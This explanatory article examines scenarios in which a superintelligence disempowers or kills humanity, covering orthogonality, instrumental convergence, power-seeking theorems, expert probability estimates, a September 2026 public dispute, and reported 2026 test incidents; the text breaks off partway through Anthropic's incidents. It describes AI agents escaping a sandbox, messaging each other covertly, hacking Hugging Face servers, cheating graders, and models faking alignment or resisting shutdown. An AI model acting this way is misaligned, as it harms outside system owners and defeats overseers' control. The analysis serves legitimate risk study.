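# Scenarios in which a superintelligence treats humans as superfluous and takes control of utilities and nuclear weapons

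## What the scenario claims

In one family of scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI), people build a system far more capable than themselves. The system does not need humans and gives no weight to their welfare. It takes control of services they depend on, such as electricity and water, or of nuclear weapons, too quickly for anyone to stop it. Humanity then dies out or survives without control over its future.

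Researchers have published versions of this scenario for years, and in September 2026 the general public rather suddenly began arguing about it. Some people used "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others meant the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* pointed out.

### Terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, quotes this definition and Good's argument that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. No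 superintelligence exists yet. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, observes that AI recently solved one of the seven most challenging problems in mathematics, but that solving particular problems is not the same as exceeding people in every domain.

An AI is *misaligned* when its goals or behaviour differ from what its makers intended. The word covers small faults as well as large ones. For example, a coding assistant is misaligned if it rewrites the tests so that its faulty program passes.

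*Takeover* means that an AI, or a group of AIs, gains power that humans cannot take back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the usual reason for expecting this from misaligned systems: they "may prefer a world where they are fully in control", and a clever one could fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. Official documents use the related term "loss of control", but don't always define it the same way. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives two definitions. In the International AI Safety Report, AI systems must come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A single uncontrolled program could therefore meet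 the EU's definition without having taken over anything.

*Disempowerment* means that humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they survive. Disempowered humans could still be numerous, healthy and rich. *Extinction* is the death of all humans. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish both from an irreversible collapse of civilisation. By their definition, a catastrophe that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived. People are scattered across the planet and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and some could adapt after the institutions around them had gone. Anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction by wrecking the world's institutions must therefore also show why nobody would survive.

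### Three senses of "superfluous"

The claim that a superintelligence would find humans superfluous runs three ideas together.

Humans are *unvalued* if their welfare carries no weight in the AI's goals. A motorist gives no weight to the welfare of insects along the road, but they don't slow him down, and he relies on some of them to pollinate his food.

Humans are an *obstacle* to the AI if it would achieve more of its goals with them gone or powerless. A factory owner might earn more if the workers' union had no power, even though she needs the workers to run the factory and may be sincerely fond of them.

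Humans are *unneeded* if the AI can keep itself running and growing without human labour. It might still value them, and they might not be a burden to it. The owner of a retired horse may still love it, and keeping it costs her very little if it grazes a field that nobody wants.

The insects, the workers and the horse each fit one description but not the other two, so none of the three descriptions implies another. People arguing about AI can easily confuse them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of this debate, wrote that "human beings consist of useful resources (such as conveniently located atoms)" and depend on many more, a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes. That is a reason to think that keeping humans would take up resources an AI could use, but it has no bearing on whether the AI could do without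 their work. *Why They Disagree* (2025) found one line of pessimistic reasoning in 14 chains of argument from 12 speakers: misaligned systems develop subgoals such as self-preservation, most possible goals "have no place for humans", and a capable enough AI therefore displaces humanity. "No place" could mean that those goals give humans no value, or that keeping humans would take up resources the AI could use to pursue them. As summarised, this reasoning does not address whether the AI could keep its own power stations running afterwards.

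### The five claims

Taken apart, the full scenario makes five claims about a superintelligence:

1. It does not value humans.
2. It gains by removing them.
3. It can manage without them.
4. It can gain control of critical utilities (electricity, water, fuel, communications and the like) or of weapons.
5. It can do so before people respond.

Two short stories in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) show how the claims fit together. In one, AI systems take over the world after a war and keep the surviving humans comfortable and entertained for as long as they need them. Once robots can run the whole economy, the AIs turn the living world, including people, into raw material. In the other story, nobody intends to kill anyone, but farmland earns more when used for solar panels and machinery than for crops, so food runs short and most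 people starve. Critch and Tsimerman present these as possibilities to avoid, and the stories provide no evidence of how likely such outcomes are.

Extinction requires some version of all five claims. An AI that gave human lives real weight would need an enormous gain to offset their loss, and an AI with nothing to gain would have no reason to act. The gain can come from something other than the deaths themselves, such as the land in the farmland story. An AI that still depended on power-station staff and chip factories would stop working without them, so it would have to manage without people, unless it misjudged its position or had goals that did not require its own survival. It would also need means that reach everyone, and control of utilities seems less effective for this than it sounds, because some people barely depend on them. Speed is probably the easiest of the five to do without.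 In the farmland story, humans have lost all their economic and political power by the time the food runs out, so they see what is happening and protest but cannot change it.

Disempowerment requires only that people be unable to take back control. An AI could give human welfare great weight and still leave humans no say. It could also keep using their labour, as conquerors generally have. The process could be slow. Two of the routes to loss of control listed in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) do not require an AI to seize anything: in one, AI systems gradually accrue economic, cultural and governmental influence, and in the other, people deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

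Sienicki and Sienicki have a formula that makes the asymmetry plain. Let $C$ be an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, let $E$ be any of their permanent endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse, disempowerment), and let $Q$ be the chance of avoiding all of those endpoints once the catastrophe has happened. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1-Q) + P(E \text{ and not } C).$$

The first term represents a sudden disaster, and the second represents a permanent loss that happens without one. A critic who shows that an AI catastrophe is unlikely, or that people would recover from it, reduces only the first term.

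Multiplying the probabilities of the five claims gives the probability that all five are true only if each figure assumes that the earlier claims are true. The claims are not independent, since an AI able to run an economy without people is also more likely to be able to take over a power grid, and to do it quickly. Someone who gives each claim 80% on its own and multiplies will get $0.8^5$, or about 33%, but if the five were either all true or all false, the answer would be 80%.

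### People with weapons, and machines in films

In this scenario the AI acts on its own goals. People could also use an obedient AI to kill on a vast scale, and preventing one danger does not prevent the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents the two dangers as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people in all areas. A misaligned AGI might take over, but a fully aligned one pursues human goals, and plausibly "no human can be trusted with that amount of power". Critch and Tsimerman sort their stories by who intends the killing: no one, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI. The stories about states, institutions and individuals fall outside the scenario as defined here.

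Many researchers fear people more than AI itself, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). The think tank RAND, in its study of extinction, also pictured humans overseeing a biological attack. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. The five most severe included weapons and cyberattacks in human hands, as well as "dangerous capabilities", to which the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm if organisations and governments took no new measures. That category covers misuse, misalignment and accidents, so the ranking doesn't show which of these the experts had in mind. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far short of extinction.

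In films such as *The Terminator* (1984), the machines are hostile. Skynet, a military network, becomes self-aware and sets out to exterminate humanity as its enemy. The scenario requires neither self-awareness nor enmity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat, since developers train AI systems towards complex strategic behaviour whether or not the systems consciously strategise. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about malice, and the dangerous AI in Bostrom's best-known example makes paperclips. Skynet does have one motive that a machine without feelings could share. In the 1991 sequel it attacks when its operators try to switch it off, and continued operation is a standard example of an *instrumental goal*, something sought because it helps to achieve another goal.

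### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. His allegation was narrower than the headlines. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he complained that safety work at Anthropic and at OpenAI, his previous employer, was inadequate under competitive pressure, not that it was fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but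 feared that it would.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him within a day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". NDTV reported that he also wrote that the risk from present models is low, and that he worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how such a system would wipe people out. Others endorsed looser versions of the claim. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks speaks of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes a post by Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week. He expects that without more robust alignment, people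 will permanently lose control of a superintelligence, and wrote that in that case "most people could die".

In response, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's own Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the arguments "just don't really hold water". He called them science fiction and said they were useful to the companies for recruiting. Philip Ball's Prospect essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, presents extinction by AI as a story that the industry itself imposed. Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, recounts that President Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax". The journalist Emily Forlini (2026) made a more limited objection in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. She took the danger seriously but found Coxon's post vague, with no proof and no specific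 examples that regulators could act on.

Forlini's objection seems the hardest to answer. Coxon himself conceded that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". The suspicion of self-interest only partly fits him, because he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested but still holds equity in OpenAI. People with an interest in a claim are also sometimes right about it. Still, he and Hubinger stated a belief in their posts without arguing for the claims it rests on, and Guerrero-Saade did not identify in his published remarks which of those claims fails. Fortune (2026) counted at least four earlier occasions since 2023 on which more senior people had given much the same warning.

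### Probability estimates

Hubinger's 10% is one of many widely varying estimates, which do not all measure the same event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to Saeri and colleagues, a forecasting tournament gave roughly 3% for extinction from AI this century. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records about 50%, with no date attached, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if neither regulation nor a coordinated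 slowdown intervenes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10–25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025), which need not mean extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, has said 10–20% and is cited elsewhere at 50%, but he told CNN that anybody who offers such numbers "is really just making a wild guess". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 survey's question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with far less disagreement than among human experts, but that agreement could easily come from training on much the same text rather than from any information the experts lack.

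## Why an AI might give human welfare no weight

The usual argument that a superintelligence would give human welfare no weight has four premises. First, a system's capability does not determine its goals. Second, training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intended. Third, most of the goals it could end up with have nothing to do with people. Fourth, almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, continued operation and no interference. Someone who accepts all four will expect a superintelligence to be indifferent to people, and that indifference to be dangerous.

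Most of the argument dates from 2003 to 2014, before anyone had trained a chatbot on a large share of the world's writing. Some parts remain more convincing than others.

### Intelligence and goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the name *orthogonality thesis* to the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal (something sought for its own sake). An AI could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi. People find this hard to imagine because they project human motives onto everything else. Bostrom borrows an illustration from a 2008 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Old science-fiction magazine covers showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if aliens would find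 the same things attractive as humans do.

Bostrom lists some limits to the thesis. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom grants in a footnote that it does not establish how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal. It implies only that a very intelligent mind would not necessarily be kind.

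Critics often doubt that an AI could be "smart" enough to defeat all of humanity but "dumb" enough to pursue silly-sounding aims, an objection that Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* includes among its frequent questions. They expect such an AI to realise that paperclips are pointless, or that killing is wrong. Bostrom's answer depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could believe every moral truth and remain unmoved. Bostrom's argument doesn't require Hume to be right, though. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire could override them, a very intelligent machine might never acquire them, or it might work so differently from us that it has nothing resembling beliefs and desires. Bostrom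 also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, the skill that would make a machine powerful.

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that AI will outgrow human control relies on *general* intelligence, the whole range of what human minds do, including asking whether a goal is worth having. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the two premises use the word in different senses, and at least one premise is false if they use it in the same sense.

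*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* proposes replacing the word "intelligence" with "efficiency" because "intelligence" has too many connotations. An argument about extremely efficient systems would use its key term in one sense throughout, but it would need a separate reason to think that efficiency alone could enable a system to overpower people. A system unable to reconsider its own goals might also have weaknesses that people could exploit.

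A better reply grants that the machine could reflect as deeply as any philosopher, but notes that it would still have to judge its goals by some standard, and the standard it has is its existing goals. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made this point to offer reassurance about a benevolent machine. Someone whose top goal is X will not choose to become a person who wants Y if they see that this would make X less likely, so a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. By the same reasoning, an unfriendly one would stay unfriendly. However, Bostrom restricted the argument to minds with one clearly identifiable top goal, and admitted that it need not apply to humans, who have competing drives. His 2014 book has a similar restriction. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) points out that the book defends orthogonality by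 appealing to stable and overwhelming goals, and supposes only that a machine *could* have them. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore still applies to some extent to a mind as muddled as ours, which might talk itself out of a bad goal or a good one.

### Whether training gives an AI the intended goals

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, give the most uncompromising version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that developers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them. A training procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody knows what most of the numbers do. Training on hard tasks favours systems that behave as if they want things, because a system that keeps steering round obstacles succeeds more often. But a system may come to want something other than what the training rewarded.

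Their main evidence for this last step is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, yet it produced a species that loves ice cream, invented the sweetener sucralose and uses contraception. Nobody who knew only the selection pressure could have predicted sucralose. They argue that a superintelligence's goals would likewise be odd by-products of its training, that the world that best satisfied those goals would have no happy, free people in it, and that the AI would be able to bring that world about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) states that superintelligence is "very likely" to be goal-oriented and "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. It concludes that "the expected outcome is human extinction" if researchers use something like today's methods and understanding.

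The evolutionary analogy is suggestive, but it is a single case and an imperfect match. Developers can watch how a system behaves, change the training and start again, whereas natural selection involved no check on what animals wanted. But a capable AI might behave well because it recognises that its developers are watching, while no animal ever tried to meet the criteria for selection.

Researchers have seen the same kind of failure on a small scale. Thorstad (2026), a critic of the argument, collects examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In *reward misspecification*, developers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want. One agent, rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly dry, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another, meant to stack a red block on a blue one, was rewarded according to the height of the red block's top when the agent released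 it. It learned to stand the red block on end and let it fall. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent learns a goal that coincided with the right one during training. An agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad accepts that such faults will occur and that some will escape notice, but he questions whether they will be large enough to support the argument. A system that cares slightly too much whether people drink green tea is misaligned but no cause for worry. The argument needs a much larger error, and he gives two examples: *catastrophic underweighting*, where the system treats human disempowerment as far less bad than it should, and *rapid swamping*, where it gives something else so much weight that an achievable amount of it outweighs the loss. He argues that no known case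 of misgeneralisation comes close to this, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it has more people to test drugs on. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, by then far from the best language model, it replied that it would not do this and that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

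GPT-4o's answer is evidence against the old picture of a literal-minded machine that carries out a badly worded wish because it cannot tell what the speaker meant. It is much weaker evidence about motives. Under the orthogonality thesis, a system can know what people value without valuing it, and incidents in 2026 showed that a model's stated principles are a poor guide to its conduct. The absence of catastrophic cases also offers limited reassurance, because no system so far has been capable of disempowering humanity. However, milder forms of the same error could appear earlier, so a long run of capable systems that treated people well would provide some reassurance.

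### From indifference to conflict

A machine can give human welfare no weight without harming anyone, as a pocket calculator does. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why a far more capable machine would come into conflict with people it was indifferent to.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave one explanation in a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives", and in a short talk on it that he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His example is a chess-playing robot. It can't play chess if it is turned off, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from doing that. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it play, and no reason to care whom it hurts in the process. It has a reason to protect its goal from alteration too, since a future version with a different goal would play less chess. Without careful design, Omohundro said, the robot would act like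 "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Omohundro's reason for expecting a machine to be single-minded comes from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel between them and never end up better off. A standard theorem shows that an agent can avoid all such traps only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of a single score. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and may save some effort.

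Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) raises a different objection, that a program's goals mean nothing outside the space it searches, so the robot's goal would not reach as far as Omohundro supposed. That is right about ordinary chess programs, which consider moves on a board that has no off switch. It is less convincing for AI systems that plan in the real world, where a plan can take into account off switches, money and other people.

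Bostrom turned Omohundro's idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five such goals, which are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. He attached exceptions to most of these. For example, an agent might alter its own final goals so that others could trust its promises, or it might not find expansion worthwhile if it lacked the technology to expand with little effort. He added that rivals with similar powers would complicate matters in ways nobody yet fully understood.

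In Bostrom's 2003 paperclip example, a well-meaning team mistakenly gives a superintelligence the top goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. People are in the way and are made of material a factory could use, though the machine isn't hostile to them. Bostrom thought a superintelligence that wanted only to serve humanity was just as conceivable.

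A paperclip maximiser might be a model employee for years. In 2012 Bostrom described when that would end, using a machine that calculates pi: it cooperates until it expects to get more digits by destroying humanity than by continuing to cooperate. A little arithmetic makes the turning point clearer. Suppose that the machine can make $a$ paperclips by working with people, or can try to seize everything and make a much larger number, $b$. The seizure succeeds with probability $q$ and kills everyone. If it fails, people switch the machine off before it makes anything, and nobody dies. Let $w$ be the weight the machine gives to humanity's survival, measured in paperclips. Seizure then has the higher expected value when

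$$qb + (1-q)w > a + w, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q(b-w) > a.$$

Suppose $a$ is a million and $b$ is a billion. If the machine gives human survival no weight, it cooperates while its chance of a successful attack is below one in a thousand and attacks when the chance is higher. Its goal is the same in both cases, so people can learn very little from its good behaviour beforehand.

Giving human welfare a positive weight does not necessarily save humans. If the chance of success is 1%, humanity's survival has to be worth at least 900 million paperclips to the machine to hold it back. A machine that valued our survival at 500 million would still attack. The argument therefore only requires the weight to be small compared with what the machine could gain, which is Thorstad's rapid swamping, and for a goal with no upper limit the possible gain is enormous.

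If the machine's goal is limited to a million paperclips, $b$ equals $a$, and it gains nothing by seizing the world. Bostrom notes in a footnote that a machine whose goal is exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, still use extra resources to check and recheck the count, if using them didn't sacrifice anything else it valued. But the hundredth recount would add so little that even a very small weight on human welfare would outweigh it.

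Yann LeCun rejects this whole picture. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans have a survival instinct and an urge to dominate because they evolved, and that machines have neither because they did not evolve. Bostrom agrees that an intelligent machine need not have human motives, and he disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He remarked that people have no drive to fill in tax returns but do so to stay out of trouble. Russell similarly told LeCun in a 2019 online debate that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot fetch coffee once someone has switched it off.

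LeCun replied that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. He in effect concedes that the instrumental reasons exist and relies on developers to build in something that outweighs them, so the dispute is again about training. *Why They Disagree* similarly traced his disagreement with Roman Yampolskiy to how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Both men think extinction unacceptable, and they agree on the current state of the technology.

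### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples. Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to state the idea mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) then proved the results that most later work builds on.

They describe the world as a finite set of states between which an agent can move. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a way of acting that collects the most reward possible. The power that a state gives the agent is, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many different reward functions:

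$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state $s$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to sooner ones. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

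In a simplified version of one of their small examples, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two spots and stay forever on whichever it prefers. The reward for each of the three places is drawn at random between 0 and 1. Shutting down has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A spot where the agent can stay or move to the other has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, each place is equally likely to be the best, so shutting down is optimal for a third of reward functions. With 99 other places to stay, it would be optimal for one in a hundred. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, where dying leads to one fixed "game over" screen and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open.

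Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions make it optimal to seek power, meaning most of the versions produced by shuffling which states get which rewards in any given reward function. If one choice leaves the agent with every option that another would, under different labels, and perhaps more, then at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first choice as favour the second, given some conditions on how the choices connect. The theorems therefore do not depend on drawing reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues also show that the result is not true by definition, by constructing an environment in which the choice with more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

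The proofs assume that the agent sees the complete state of a finite world and acts perfectly in it, and that the world has the right kind of symmetry. The general result about avoiding shutdown applies to agents that maximise long-run average reward. Above all, "most" counts every shuffled version of a reward function equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, so some versions are more likely than others. They do not claim to have proved that a superintelligence would seek power, and they describe the step from keeping one's own options open to taking resources from everyone else as a conjecture.

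According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to a broad class of decision-makers whose objectives can vary across a family of goals. The same paper reports Turner's view that trained systems do not optimise reward. Training uses rewards to shape a system, but the system need not adopt reward as its goal. If that view is right, a theorem about reward functions does not carry over directly to the goals that a system learns.

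The first of Thorstad's more basic objections concerns power, which the theorems define as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save the whales will seek power in that sense too. An agent bent on disempowering humanity would probably resist shutdown, but that does not make it likely that an agent will have that goal. Thorstad compares power to money, which would help with many of his goals. He would still not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

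Thorstad then tests the counting argument by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders of the argument must either accept that this is an easy way to make AI safe or reply that a sensible agent would see all those sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case they no longer treat the number of states as a guide to what agents want. Thorstad's objection seems right, because how many options a choice offers depends partly on how finely someone divides up the world. A count of reward functions therefore cannot serve as a probability without some account of where the agent's goals come from.

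Dmitri Gallow tested convergence more directly in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He supposed that an agent's desires were random and asked which kinds of choices would then be more likely to be rational. He found a tendency to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or allow more choices later. He found no such tendency for the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation and gathering resources. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might leave an AI with fewer options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

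Bostrom's supporters can answer that an agent with random desires is a strange thing to study, since it is as likely to want its own destruction as its survival. They have in mind goals that concern the outside world and extend into the future, such as curing a disease or running a business. Staying in operation and having more resources help with such goals, and companies would pay to have an AI pursue them. This defence seems fair, but it makes convergence depend on people *selecting* AI systems for certain goals, whereas the claim that an AI's goals would leave humans out usually depends on treating goals as though nobody had selected them. The two arguments are compatible only if training readily produces ambition but not concern for people.

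### Are learned goals a random draw?

Few of the countless goals an AI could have involve human welfare. But an AI's goals aren't chosen at random, so this doesn't by itself show that an AI is likely to give human welfare no weight.

In 2012 Bostrom listed three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. One could rely on its designers' skill, on the instrumental reasons that nearly all goals share, or on inheritance, since an AI copied from a human brain might keep that person's motives. He also thought it would be easier to create an AI that wanted paperclips than one with human-like values. That was reasonable if programmers had to write the goal out by hand, because human values take longer to specify than "count the paperclips". Developers of large language models instead train a system to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then train it further to be useful and well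 behaved. This is more like inheritance than programming, and it is hard to see how it would produce a machine that cared *only* about paperclips.

Thorstad has a good argument against treating an AI's values as a random draw from an urn. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and someone tells him that the numbers could just as easily have been reversed. If the list also includes blackmail and murder, most ways of shuffling the numbers favour a crime. But having more crimes to choose from doesn't make him more likely to be a criminal. How he acquired his values matters, and an AI acquires its values in training.

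His argument assumes that a machine learns morality as a decently brought-up person does, coming to care about it while coming to understand it. Training on text produces an ability to predict what people write, but people write as swindlers and torturers as well as friends, and being able to predict all of them does not by itself give a system any of their motives. Developers then try to train the system to have one consistent character. They also reward it for succeeding at long tasks, which pushes it towards whatever works. How much of the inherited concern for people survives that pressure is an empirical question that neither the orthogonality thesis nor the theorems can settle.

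An AI that faithfully inherited human values might still give human welfare too little weight. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that a superintelligence could be as far ahead of us as we are of "frogs or fieldmice". Most people wish field mice no harm, and some would go out of their way to spare one, but farmers still plough the fields because they value the harvest more than the mice. An AI that had learned its values from human writing could well regard people in the same way. For systems built as they are now, too small a weight looks like a more likely danger than a weight of exactly zero. Nobody can yet measure that weight by inspecting a trained system's internals, so most of the available evidence comes from how present models behave when people, or other people's property, are in the way of a task.

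## How present AI models treat people and systems outside their task

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI models had hacked real computer systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The tests called for attacks on practice targets, and nobody had asked the models to touch anyone else's computers. These incidents, together with a similar one at a British government institute, are the best evidence so far of how a capable AI treats outsiders who are in the way of its task.

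The same break-in can have several explanations. A *reckless* model gives some weight to outsiders but continues without checking whether it is harming them. An *indifferent* model gives them no weight and would continue even if it knew it was harming them. A *power-seeking* model would try to gain more access and control than its task required, and to keep them afterwards.

### The Hugging Face incident

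In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The models ran as *agents*, meaning they worked unsupervised over many steps, writing out their reasoning and operating a computer. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an unreleased research model.

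The agents found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service, and then a way onto the internet. Some searched outside companies' systems for help with their test, mainly those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios, they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and took full control of at least one. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, led OpenAI to discover all this. One of its teams had already noticed some forbidden internet access, and an agent using the internal service for messages, in late May.

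The agents were trying to pass the test, and most of them had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They had then read in published material about the test that a grader would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

Some of the agents recognised they were doing wrong. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and, soon after, "Yet goal solution." Another paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure without permission, but resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to join ("clearly unethical. We won't"), and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Most of the agents behind the main attack were copies of one model, so whether a copy respected outsiders probably depended a good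 deal on what it had just read.

OpenAI blames the incident on missing safeguards and on four habits of its models, which were cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. During training, agents had increasingly hunted for hidden files and grading code, and the training process had reinforced this. In a later test, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, which suggests that much of its restraint came from those instructions and software.

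### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records, eventually scanning about 481 million transcripts. Its September 2026 assessment describes four incidents, each involving a different Claude model. All four took place in exercises built by one outside partner, in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a configuration error.

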